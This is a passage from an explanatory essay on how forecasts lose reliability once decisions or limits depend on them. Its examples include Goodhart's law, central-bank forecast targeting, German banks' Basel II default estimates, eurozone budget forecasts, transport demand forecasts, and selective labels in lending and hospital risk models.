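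The bank's honest forecast of inflation is 2% every year. It is right on average but has no resolution, like Ann's constant 40% chance of rain. The useful forecast is the projection of inflation without a change of policy, but it is never tested against actual inflation.

### Relations that break

In the 1970s several central banks noticed that some measure of the money supply had moved closely with spending and prices, and set targets for its growth. These relationships then deteriorated. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure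 on it "for control purposes". The better-known and much broader version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

Targeting a measure can make it less reliable. For example, when a central bank restrains the deposits that count as money, banks and their customers can move to others that don't count, so the official figure no longer reflects how much people can spend. Selection could also explain some of what Goodhart saw. Central banks picked the measures with the best past records, and the best of several records usually makes a measure look slightly better than it is.

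The thermostat effect differs from Goodhart's law because nothing in the economy has changed. If the bank stopped reacting, the same shocks would move inflation as much as before. When a relation breaks down under Goodhart's law, the signal gets worse, and the bank would be wrong to keep relying on it.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such collapses. A statistical relation estimated under one policy reflects what people expected of that policy, so it may not hold under a new one. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which shows inflation tending to be higher when unemployment is low. Milton Friedman had argued in 1968 that a government could hold unemployment below its natural level only by letting inflation accelerate, since workers would come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages. Inflation did rise, and later inflation and unemployment occurred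 together, as Cochrane (2018) describes in *Friedman 1968 at 50*. Lucas identified a cause, people's expectations, and his critique applies to any change of policy, while Goodhart's law is an observation about variables that the authorities try to control.

Woodford thinks economists sometimes invoke the critique too broadly, but he finds it especially serious for indicators, such as bond yields, that respond because investors expect inflation. These indicators tend to attract central bankers because they give early warning, but Woodford argues that they are worse guides than signals that respond directly to the causes of inflation, whether or not anyone has noticed those causes.

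### Forecasters who expect the bank to react

Suppose the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and relies on a resident who looks out of the window and forecasts the indoor temperature. If she trusts the system, she will forecast 20°C even in a blizzard, so the heating will stay off and her forecast will be wrong.

In Woodford's version, a private forecaster sees the shock s and the central bank sees only her inflation forecast, f. The bank responds with u = −λf, where λ is the strength of its response. The forecaster wants the smallest possible squared error and knows the rule, so her forecast has to satisfy f = s − λf, which gives

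f = s / (1 + λ)

Her forecast understates the shock by a factor of 1 + λ. To cancel the shock, the bank would have to multiply her forecast by 1 + λ, but it multiplies by λ, which can never equal 1 + λ. If the bank starts by responding one for one, she forecasts half the shock. The bank then doubles its response, she forecasts a third of the shock, and so on indefinitely. For any fixed λ she can still make a correct forecast, as the fixed-point argument implies, but no λ is the bank's best response to her resulting forecasts.

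The bank could choose a very large λ. With λ = 99, a shock of one percentage point raises inflation by only 0.01. But the correct forecast is then 0.01, and if the forecaster mistakenly announces 0.11, inflation moves by 9.9 points. Woodford remarks that this gives her extreme power over the economy, "on the understanding that it will not be rational" for her to use it.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, extended the argument to a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both demand and supply. When the bank strictly targets private inflation forecasts, the model typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no state in which everyone's forecasts are the best available given how everyone else, including the bank, behaves. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly, and looser rules based on forecasts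 are prone to multiple equilibria.

Woodford's earlier paper shows how that second problem arises. A central bank watches the gap between interest rates on shorter and longer loans, and creates more money when the gap suggests that people want to hold more. This reduces fluctuations in prices and output. But if the bank reacts too strongly, people who expect inflation for no good reason can move interest rates. The bank then mistakes the movement for a greater demand for money and supplies it, and prices rise as expected. With the values in Woodford's illustration, this can happen once the bank adds more than 4% to the money supply for each percentage point of the gap. A response just below that limit still leaves fluctuations 60% as large as with no response.

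Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank needs its own structural model, an explicit account of what causes inflation and how policy affects it. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, reports their suggestion that the bank still draw on private forecasters by asking which shocks they expect, rather than what inflation they expect, and putting the answers into its model. Bernanke and Woodford also propose a milder version, in which the bank explains publicly why its forecast differs from private ones.

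Woolsey objects that this argument assumes every forecaster knows the true model. In practice the bank and the forecasters disagree about how the economy works, so a private forecast reflects the forecaster's model as well as any shock, and a bank that ignores "wrong" forecasts may be ignoring the better model. The objection doesn't restore the simple rule, though, because forecasters with different models will still allow for the bank's reaction if they know about it.

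### Prices that anticipate a rescue

Bank regulators often hear that they should watch market prices, because investors with money at stake may know things examiners miss. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study what happens to those prices when investors know the regulator is watching them.

In a simplified case, a regulator's help adds 2 billion to a bank's value but costs the regulator something, so the regulator wants to help only banks worth less than 5 billion. Investors know the bank's value, but the regulator sees only the price.

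| Value without help | What the regulator wants | Price if investors expect that |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | help | 4 |
| 4 | help | 6 |
| 6 | no help | 6 |
| 8 | no help | 8 |

At a price of 6, the regulator can't tell whether a bank is sound and worth 6 without help, or weak and worth 4 without help but expected to receive it. If the regulator helps at that price, the sound bank would be worth 8, so its price could not have been 6. If it doesn't help, the weak bank would be worth only 4. Because banks with the same price get the same treatment, banks with different values before help must have different prices. But the regulator could then infer each bank's value from its price and help only the weak ones, and the banks worth 4 and 6 would again have the same price. No equilibrium exists. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a market in which dealers refuse to quote prices for banks in the ambiguous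 range.

The regulator can solve this problem by gathering its own information. Banks with the same price differ in value by 2, so an examination whose error is always below 1 can tell them apart. If the error can exceed 1, the problem returns. If the maximum error is only slightly below 1, there may also be bad equilibria, with too many rescues if the regulator watches share prices and too few if it watches debt prices. Market information therefore can't replace inspection, even under the model's generous assumption that investors know everything.

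Bond and colleagues also find that the bad equilibria disappear if the regulator watches share and debt prices together, or publishes its examination result before trading. Neither remedy helps if the examination is poor, and a bank that expects publication may be less open with its examiners. A prediction market works no matter how little the regulator knows. Suppose a contract pays 1 if the bank is rescued. If the share price is 6, a contract price of 1 means the bank was worth 4 before the rescue, while a contract price of 0 means it is worth 6. But everyone has to be able to verify whether a rescue took place.

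The regulator could also commit in advance to a rule based on the price alone, which would make the price a gate. An equilibrium then exists, but the regulator must act against its preference over a range of bank values at least as wide as the benefit of the help. In the example, it might have to rescue some banks worth between 5 and 7.

The argument depends on the action raising the price. If the regulator instead protects depositors by selling off a weak bank's assets cheaply, shareholders lose, the prices of weak banks fall further, and the regulator can identify those banks perfectly from the price. Some evidence suggests that investors do anticipate help. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and co-authors in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009), Bond and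 Goldstein add that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if corrective action is coming, so less information reaches the price.

Central banks have a comparable problem with the expectations they try to manage. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, point out that when a bank succeeds in shaping what investors believe, prices reflect the bank's own views. After the Federal Reserve began to emphasise money growth in October 1979, the variance of Treasury bill yields around the weekly money announcement rose more than thirtyfold. Traders were reacting largely to how they thought the Federal Reserve, and each other, would react. Morris and Shin also cite research on five countries with inflation targets, where long-term inflation expectations stopped following actual inflation. That is a success for policy, but it means the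 bank can learn very little from surveys of those expectations.

### Money targets in Britain

In March 1980 the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, announced targets for the growth of sterling M3, a broad measure of money, for several years ahead. Within a few months sterling M3 was growing faster than its target range. Keeping to the target would have meant raising interest rates, but industry was in a deep recession. The government cut the rate by one percentage point that summer and by two more in November, accepting that policy had been restrictive enough.

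The relation between sterling M3 and the economy seems to have broken, because the measure indicated loose policy while the economy was contracting. If policy had been offsetting a good signal, sterling M3 could have varied while inflation and output stayed steady. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) called it the prime example of Goodhart's law, and joked that the measure would soon be reliable again because nobody would pay attention to the latest target. Other countries had similar trouble. Goodhart quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Fuhrer, an economist at the Boston Federal Reserve, quotes Alan Greenspan telling Congress in 1993 that money's historical relationships with income and prices had "largely broken down".

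Britain's record can't establish that the target caused the break, though, because much else was changing at the same time, and what would have happened without the target is unknown.

### The bank's own forecast as the target

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson proposed in 1997 that a central bank should target its own inflation forecast, using its model and current data to find the right interest rate. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* defends the approach and names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as its main users. These banks publish projections and use them to justify their decisions.

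Two features protect this method from the failures above. It relies on everything the bank knows, so it suffers less than a money target did when one statistical relation breaks down. The bank also uses shocks, not other people's forecasts of the result, as inputs to its model, which is why Bernanke and Woodford had few objections to Svensson's proposal.

But the published forecast is hard to assess. If the method works, the forecast for two years ahead is always about 2%, so we can learn little from its record about how well the bank predicts inflation. Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, add that the figures central banks routinely publish are projections, and show that it is very difficult to infer from them what the bank really expects.

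Woodford's equation implies one more test. If policy has offset everything the bank could foresee, inflation should miss the target unpredictably, and about equally often in each direction. According to the Bank of England's 2013 speech *Inflation targeting and the MPC's forward guidance*, British inflation had been above its 2% target in 54 of the previous 60 months and had averaged 3%. This is weaker evidence of a predictable miss than 54 independent readings would be, because annual inflation rates overlap from month to month and one large shock can keep them high for a year. But the Bank's central projection in August 2013 also had inflation above target until the second half of 2015. The Bank evidently foresaw part of the miss and chose not to remove it quickly, which its remit allowed because it was also supposed to support growth and employment. The record therefore reflects some mixture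 of surprises and deliberate tolerance, and the inflation figures alone aren't enough to separate them.

### Unemployment thresholds

With interest rates near zero after the financial crisis, central banks tried to reassure borrowers that rates would stay there. The Federal Reserve first gave dates. In August 2011 it expected rates to stay exceptionally low until at least mid-2013, and by January 2012 it had moved the date to late 2014 (Campbell, 2012). In December 2012 it replaced dates with conditions, saying rates would stay low at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, inflation one to two years ahead was "projected to be" no more than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Appelbaum (2012), in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target*, reported that the Federal Reserve had never publicised such a specific economic objective.

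The Bank of England followed in August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%. It said it would not consider raising its rate from 0.5% until unemployment fell to 7%. The New Statesman (2013) reported that the Bank did not expect unemployment to reach 7% until mid-2016, while the consultancy Cebr (2013) placed this beyond the end of the Bank's forecast.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
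| Announced | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Date the bank's forecast implied | 2015 | mid-2016 or later |
| Unemployment first below the threshold | April 2014 (6.3%) | three months to February 2014 (6.9%) |
| First rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The Bank of England's forecast of when unemployment would fall to 7% was wrong by more than two years. Weak productivity is a likelier explanation than the effect of the guidance itself. The Bank expected output per worker to recover, so that firms could meet rising demand without much hiring, but productivity stayed weak and firms hired more people. A believable promise of low rates can also reduce unemployment by encouraging spending, but the Bank published the forecast together with the promise and presumably allowed for this. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase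 until second half of 2016* estimated that reaching 7% would take about 750,000 more jobs, which is a lot for the promise to produce within months.

The second error was about what 7% would mean. Unemployment was a proxy for pressure on prices, but after it fell past the threshold, the Bank saw no need to raise rates for more than three years. The Bank could wait because, as Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes, it had insisted that 7% was a threshold and not a trigger. It had already replaced the guidance with a vaguer version in February 2014, and the Federal Reserve did the same that March.

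The thresholds still handled a bad forecast better than the dates had. The Federal Reserve had to announce a new date each time its outlook changed, whereas a threshold based on measured unemployment is reached sooner if jobs return sooner. The thresholds worked less well for households and firms that had planned around 2016.

The Federal Reserve's inflation condition could not work in this way, because it was a projection. Using a projection made sense, since interest rates take a year or more to affect prices and waiting for measured inflation would mean acting late. But a committee that foresees inflation of 3% can plan to raise rates earlier, and once it includes that plan in the projection, the projected figure falls. If the projection assumes whatever policy the committee thinks right, it exceeds 2.5% only when the committee expects that policy to fail to keep inflation below the limit,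 or decides to tolerate the excess. The Bank of England had a similar escape clause, which would end its guidance if, "in the MPC's view" (the MPC is its Monetary Policy Committee), inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to reach 2.5%. In both cases, as with many budget forecasts, the people constrained by the limit also produced the forecast.

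## Do forecasts become biased when a limit depends on them?

A bank or government that must keep a forecast within a limit has a reason to prefer forecasts that meet it. That doesn't show its forecasts are wrong, and a run of errors in the convenient direction may only reflect a bad decade. Better evidence comes from comparing forecasts of the same thing, only some of which counted towards a limit. Economists have found such comparisons for bank loans and government budgets. Errors in transport forecasts are larger, but the comparisons there are weaker.

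### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the international Basel I rules of 1988, a bank needed 8 of capital for every 100 it lent to a company without security, however risky the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. An estimate of 0.38%, the median in the German data, leads to a requirement of about 5.2 per 100 lent, and an estimate of 0.54% leads to about 6.1.

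The rule depends on calibration because the regulators who set the formula assumed that the estimates would match default rates on average. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested this assumption with the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only the 45 that adopted the new approach reported the estimates needed for the test, and most of those were very large.

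These banks could not move all their loans to the new rules at once, because supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans, and the process could take up to five years. The comparison group is the loans that were still waiting to move. The banks estimated default probabilities for these loans too, but those estimates had no effect on capital requirements.

| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Waiting for approval |
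|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For every 10,000 loans under the new rules, the banks expected 176 defaults and had 259. For loans still waiting to move to the new rules, they expected slightly more defaults than occurred. An earlier version of the paper, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), gave the shortfall under the new rules as 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

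A recession would not explain this difference. Models fitted to past data tend to forecast too few defaults in a downturn and too many in a recovery, and Germany had both in these years. The estimates for the waiting loans were close to the default rate in 2008 and too high afterwards, while the estimates for loans under the new rules were too low in every year.

The two groups might still contain different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared two banks' estimates for the same company, where one bank's loan was already under the new rules and the other's was not yet. Loan contracts usually put a company that defaults on one loan in default on all of them, so the two banks should arrive at similar probabilities. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that set capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower. A general worsening of loans can't explain this gap, because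 it would affect both banks' estimates.

Supervisors did not approve the models in random order. The approved models should have been more accurate than the others, because banks began with the loans for which they had the most data and supervisors held back weak models. The approved models were slightly better at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not (they had higher resolution), but they were worse calibrated.

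The comparison has two weaknesses. Banks needed supervisors to approve their models for the waiting loans, which gave them a reason to be careful, or even cautious, with those estimates. That caution may account for part of the gap between the groups. The register also did not record estimates until 2008, so nobody can check how accurate the same banks were before the reform. Neither weakness explains why the estimates under the new rules were lower than actual default rates.

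### Larger errors where they save more

The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an estimate from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces required capital much more than lowering one from 5% to 4.6%. If banks were responding to the rule, the lowest estimates should be the furthest off. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 lent, from the estimate | Capital per 100 lent, from actual defaults |
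|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts many underestimates in the lowest group and many overestimates in the highest. But the estimates in the highest group were also too low, whereas honest errors should have made them too high.

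Other comparisons avoid the sorting problem by looking at different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks with less capital to spare, and those that earned more of their income from lending, reported lower probabilities of default. If the 45 banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

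The errors were larger for new loans, and the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their estimates for existing ones. When a loan moved from the waiting group to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly. Behn and colleagues compared loans granted in the year after the reform with loans granted in the year before. Under the new rules, estimates for the later loans fell short of default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and 1 point more in 2010. There was no such difference among loans still outside the new rules.

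Behn and colleagues suspect that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks estimate a company's risk honestly, with errors in both directions. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, can offer the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register contains only the most optimistic of the five estimates. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they found that banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, even when lending to the same company in the same year, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the rates had to be inferred from companies' accounts for a much smaller sample, and because a bank with little competition can also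 charge more.

Supervisors had approved all of these models. They assessed each model separately, so each check covered far fewer loans than the study did, and it is easy to miss an error of a percentage point in a small sample. They also didn't see the interest rates.

### The same score, a different borrower

A forecasting model can also become biased without anyone adjusting it. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, lenders increasingly sold the loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors saw reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower expected to lose their job. Lenders therefore had less reason to ask about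 such things.

Suppose that among applicants with a certain credit score, 5% of those who would pass an interview would default on a loan, as would 15% of those who would fail it. If lenders interview applicants and lend only to those who pass, a model fitted to their records will forecast a 5% default rate for that score. If lenders then drop the interviews, and half of their new borrowers with that score would have failed one, 10% of those borrowers will default. The model will still forecast 5%, half the actual rate, because neither the model nor its inputs have changed.

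Rajan, Seru and Vig found the same kind of failure in the mortgage data. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors. An earlier version of the paper shows that a default model fitted to years with little securitisation forecast too few defaults in later years. The errors were concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores and few documents, for whom the unreported information mattered most. Falling house prices also raised defaults after 2006, so the rise in defaults alone is weak evidence that incentives changed. Stronger evidence is that the model failed most for the borrowers whom lenders had previously needed to investigate.

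Goodhart's law describes this case better than it describes a bank that shades its own estimate, since the relation between score and default changed.

### Budget forecasts and the 3% limit

Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3% of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces. Each year, they send the European Commission forecasts for at least the next three years. A government with a deficit above the limit is in less trouble if its forecasts show the deficit soon falling below 3%. In 2000, for example, the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP in one year's time, below 1% in two years and a surplus in three. The deficit turned out to be between 4 and 5%. The government produced a similar forecast every year for the next ten years.

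Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared official budget forecasts with actual budgets in 17 European countries, using data mostly from 1999 to 2011. On average, governments forecast budget balances that were too favourable by 0.52% of GDP one year ahead, 1.29% two years ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. General optimism could explain these errors, so Frankel and Schreger tested whether euro countries were more optimistic when they were above the 3% deficit limit. They used countries outside the euro as the comparison because those countries did not face sanctions for exceeding it.

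Among countries with deficits above 3% of GDP, euro members' forecasts were more optimistic than other countries' by about 1.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2% two years ahead. These estimates control for the state of the economy, the size of the deficit and anything that affected all countries in a given year. The working-paper version, *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* (2012), adds that euro members below the 3% limit were no more biased than other countries.

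Before the financial crisis, euro countries also only once forecast a deficit above the 3% limit two years ahead. The distribution of actual deficits had no similar break at 3%, and euro countries exceeded the limit more often than the other countries did.

The estimate of 1.7% is less secure than the finding that forecasts above 3% are missing. Only five of the 17 countries stayed outside the euro throughout, so the comparison group is small. The crisis that began in 2008 also hit several euro countries with large deficits unusually hard, and adjusting for each year's average error removes only the part of the shock that all countries shared. When Frankel and Schreger allowed optimism to rise gradually with the deficit in euro countries, the separate effect of crossing 3% was no longer statistically significant. Their data therefore show clearly that euro countries with large deficits were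 too optimistic, but not that the error jumps at the limit.

Private forecasts provide a check that doesn't depend on how the crisis turned out. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compares official forecasts with private forecasts of the same budgets, made at about the same time and collected in Consensus Economics' monthly survey. Governments were more optimistic than the private forecasters by 0.26% of GDP one year ahead (123 forecasts from 12 countries) and by 0.48% two years ahead (95 forecasts from 10 countries). The private forecasts showed no gap at the 3% limit. They often put euro countries over it, and they were usually right.

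Some of this difference may come from honest forecasts. A government's forecast assumes that it will make the spending cuts and tax rises it has promised, while private forecasters can discount promises they don't believe. A finance minister may sincerely expect to cut spending and then lose the vote in parliament. Either way, a forecast of a deficit below 3% gives the Commission little evidence that the deficit will be below 3%.

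### Does an independent forecaster help?

Some European governments had an independent public body that published its own budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that among euro countries above the limit, those with such a body had official forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead, enough to cancel the extra bias. But they warn that countries that care about honest forecasts may be more likely to create such a body, so the body itself may explain only part of the difference. No country in the European data was legally obliged to use the independent forecast, so the study can't show how such an obligation would affect official forecasts.

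Since 2000, Chile has required an independent panel of experts to supply forecasts for its budget. Its official forecasts were not too optimistic afterwards, even in booms. Britain went further in 2010 by creating the Office for Budget Responsibility, which itself produces the official forecast used to judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules.

The main rule the government adopted in October 2024 required revenue to cover day-to-day spending by the financial year 2029–30. Headroom is the margin by which the forecast meets this rule. In March 2025 it was £9.9 billion, and the OBR put the probability of meeting the rule at 54%. In November 2025 it was about £22 billion, with a probability of 59%. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, both pairs of figures imply a standard deviation of nearly £100 billion. The headroom was about a tenth of that in March and between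 a fifth and a quarter in November.

However, the gate is pass or fail, so a small change in the forecast can make the government fail. In March 2025, the OBR found that the government would miss the rule by £4.1 billion without new measures. The government announced welfare cuts and other savings, which brought the headroom back to £9.9 billion, the same as in October 2024. Ministers could not change the forecasting method, but they treated the forecast as a target by changing the policies that went into it.

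Some of those policies are years away and may never happen. The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, even if it doubts the government will follow through. For many years, stated policy was that fuel duty would rise with inflation, and the forecast counted the revenue, but chancellors froze or cut the duty every year from 2011 to 2025. An independent forecaster can't remove this kind of optimism, because it comes from assumptions the law requires.

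Independent forecasters still make honest errors. Like the Bank of England, the OBR repeatedly expected British productivity to recover faster than it did. In November 2025, it cut its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. This lowered expected revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion, more than the whole headroom of the previous March. Frankel and Schreger note that private forecasters, like governments, failed to foresee the financial crisis.

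At the November 2025 Budget, the government said that the OBR would assess the fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, while still publishing two forecasts. This should reduce how often a minor revision forces a change of policy. It doesn't make the forecast more accurate, and a government that starts the year with little headroom can still lose it by the next assessment.

### Passengers who did not come

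Public funding for a railway or a road often depends on forecast demand, because more users mean larger benefits to set against the cost. In a 2005 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. The forecasts were too high for nine out of ten railways, and passenger numbers were on average 51% below forecast. Traffic on the 183 roads was on average 9.5% above forecast, but for half of them the forecast was off by more than 20% in either direction. Accuracy had not improved over the 30 years of data.

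Flyvbjerg argues that much of the error in rail forecasts is strategic. Promoters compete for limited public money, so they have a reason to overstate passenger numbers and understate costs. He reasons that honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, and that forecasters should have learned from them over three decades. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered a different explanation, which Flyvbjerg also accepts for some projects. People who plan a project in detail tend to think about how it should go and overlook how similar projects went, so they would be too optimistic even with nothing to gain.

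The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that selection could produce the same pattern without dishonesty or optimism. Suppose ten proposed railway lines would each attract 10 million passengers a year, and honest forecasters overestimate five of them by 4 million and underestimate the other five by 4 million. If the government funds only lines with forecasts above 12 million, it builds the five with forecasts of 14 million, and each falls short by 29%. The ten forecasts were right on average, but nobody finds out that the other five were too low, because those lines were never built.

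Selection could account for an average shortfall of 51% only if many rejected railways had forecasts that were far too low. Without those forecasts, researchers can't say how much of the shortfall comes from selection. Comparing railways with roads doesn't settle the matter either, because railway promoters may have had more reason to exaggerate, but passenger numbers on a new railway are also harder to predict than traffic on a road that already carries cars.

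Later evidence on roads is more encouraging. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (2021), by Jawad Hoque, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues, compares forecast and actual traffic for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was on average 6% below forecast, and the typical error was 17% above or below. More recent forecasts were more accurate. Projects that opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s tended to carry more traffic than forecast, and later ones less, partly because unemployment was high after 2008. This change looks more like difficulty predicting the economy than persistent exaggeration. The study does not cover railways, where the largest errors were.

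### Correcting a forecast by its past errors

Flyvbjerg's remedy, based on the work of Kahneman and Tversky, is reference-class forecasting. The planner finds a group of similar completed projects, works out how far their forecasts were from the results, and adjusts the new forecast by the same proportion. The British Department for Transport adopted the method for costs in 2004, using figures that Flyvbjerg prepared with the consultancy COWI. Railway planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost to reduce the chance of overspending to 50%, or 57% to reduce it to 20%. An estimate of £255 million would therefore become a budget of £357 million or £400 million.

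The method recalibrates forecasts, so it can make them right on average, but it does not improve their resolution and can penalize honest forecasters. Suppose two proposed lines would each carry 10 million passengers. An honest promoter forecasts 10 million, while another forecasts 20 million. If past projects like these carried two thirds of their forecast traffic, the corrected figures are 6.7 million and 13.3 million. The total is right, but if the government funds lines with corrected forecasts above 8 million, it rejects the honest promoter's line and funds the other. Honest promoters will learn to exaggerate, and as exaggeration grows, the government will need a larger correction.

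The correction therefore works best when planners are unintentionally optimistic. Flyvbjerg recognises that people who want to mislead have little reason to use it properly, and also recommends giving forecasters and promoters a financial stake in accuracy.

### Telling the causes apart

Deliberate shading, selection and changed behaviour can all leave a record of forecasts that are wrong in the convenient direction. Three comparisons help to tell them apart.

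| Comparison | If forecasters shade their numbers | If the gate selects optimistic forecasts | If people behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for existing cases when the limit is introduced | may shift | stay the same | stay the same |
| A forecast by an outsider with the same data and no stake | is more accurate | is more accurate | is just as wrong |
| Errors over all candidates, including rejected ones | remain | disappear | remain |

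The budget evidence suggests that governments shaded their forecasts or did not keep their promises. Selection can't explain the bias, because every euro government submits a forecast whatever it shows, and private forecasters were more accurate. The subprime evidence suggests that behaviour changed, because a model became inaccurate without being altered.

The German banks are harder to classify. Their estimates for existing loans stayed the same, which counts against a simple downward adjustment. The errors grew with new loans, as expected under either selection or changed behaviour, but a bank that wanted to lower its estimates without alerting supervisors would also start with new loans. Researchers could test for selection if every bank that considered a loan had to report its estimate, even if it didn't make the loan. A complete record of rejected railway proposals would not allow the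 same test, because those lines were not built.

An independent forecaster has no motive to shade a forecast, whether of a government's budget deficit or of the abilities of a developer's AI system. To correct for selection, a government can lower the forecasts for projects it is about to approve, and lower them more when they are less reliable. Neither remedy helps when the people being forecast respond to the rule, so Behn and colleagues doubt that the banks' estimates would have been accurate even if supervisors had built the models. The revised international rules of 2017, part of Basel III, instead set a floor on the capital requirement. The floor limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by reporting a low estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

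## How can a forecast be scored after the decision it set off?

Behn and colleagues could check the German banks' estimates because requiring a bank to hold more capital does nothing to stop its borrowers from defaulting. Many other gates trigger an action that makes the forecast event less likely. When the action prevents the event, a correct warning looks the same in the record as a false alarm.

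Take the infection-control team again, whose hospital restricts visits and isolates patients whenever the team warns of an outbreak. Suppose the hospital has acted on 100 warnings, and outbreaks followed 10 of them. A critic could call the other 90 false alarms, while the team could reply that it prevented 70 outbreaks. The record can't settle the dispute, because the outbreak rate after a warning depends on two unknown quantities:

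outbreak rate after a warning = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of outbreaks that safeguards prevent)

| Risk without safeguards | Share prevented | Outbreaks after 100 warnings | Outbreaks prevented | Average gain per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | seven eighths | 10 | 70 | +40 |
| 0.2 | half | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.1 | none | 10 | 0 | −30 |

The last column uses the earlier costs of 100 for an outbreak and 30 for a week of safeguards. The warnings are very valuable in the first row and a waste of money in the other two. More years of the same records wouldn't show which row is correct, since all three lead to 10 outbreaks per 100 warnings.

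The weeks without a warning are easier to score because the hospital did not intervene. The hospital can therefore learn how often it missed an outbreak, but not how often it acted needlessly.

### Cases that the gate removes

Some gates prevent anyone from observing the forecast outcome. A bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from.

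Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The bank's model gives 700 of them a 5% risk of default and the other 300 a 20% risk, and the bank lends only to the 700. If 35 of those 700 default, the model looks perfectly calibrated, but the 20% forecast hasn't been tested. The default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 3.5%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 33.5%, if all of them would have.

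Exceptions to the rule can make matters worse. Suppose loan officers overrule the model for 30 of the 300 risky applicants because of something the model leaves out, such as a new job, and two of the 30 default. The officers chose those 30 because they looked safer than the rest, so an analyst who takes their default rate of about 7% as the risk for all 300 might wrongly conclude that the model is too strict. Fybish and Susnjak add that the problem can carry over to the next model, since the bank may train it only on approved loans.

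### Risk models in hospitals

Hospital risk models suffer mainly from the prevented-event problem. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance of death for 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients and 5% for the rest, and both forecasts are right. The hospital then gives the 100 high-risk patients intensive care, and four of them die instead of 40.

Doctors often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In this example, the AUC falls from 0.70 before the hospital uses the model to 0.49 afterwards, so the model seems useless even though using it saved 36 lives.

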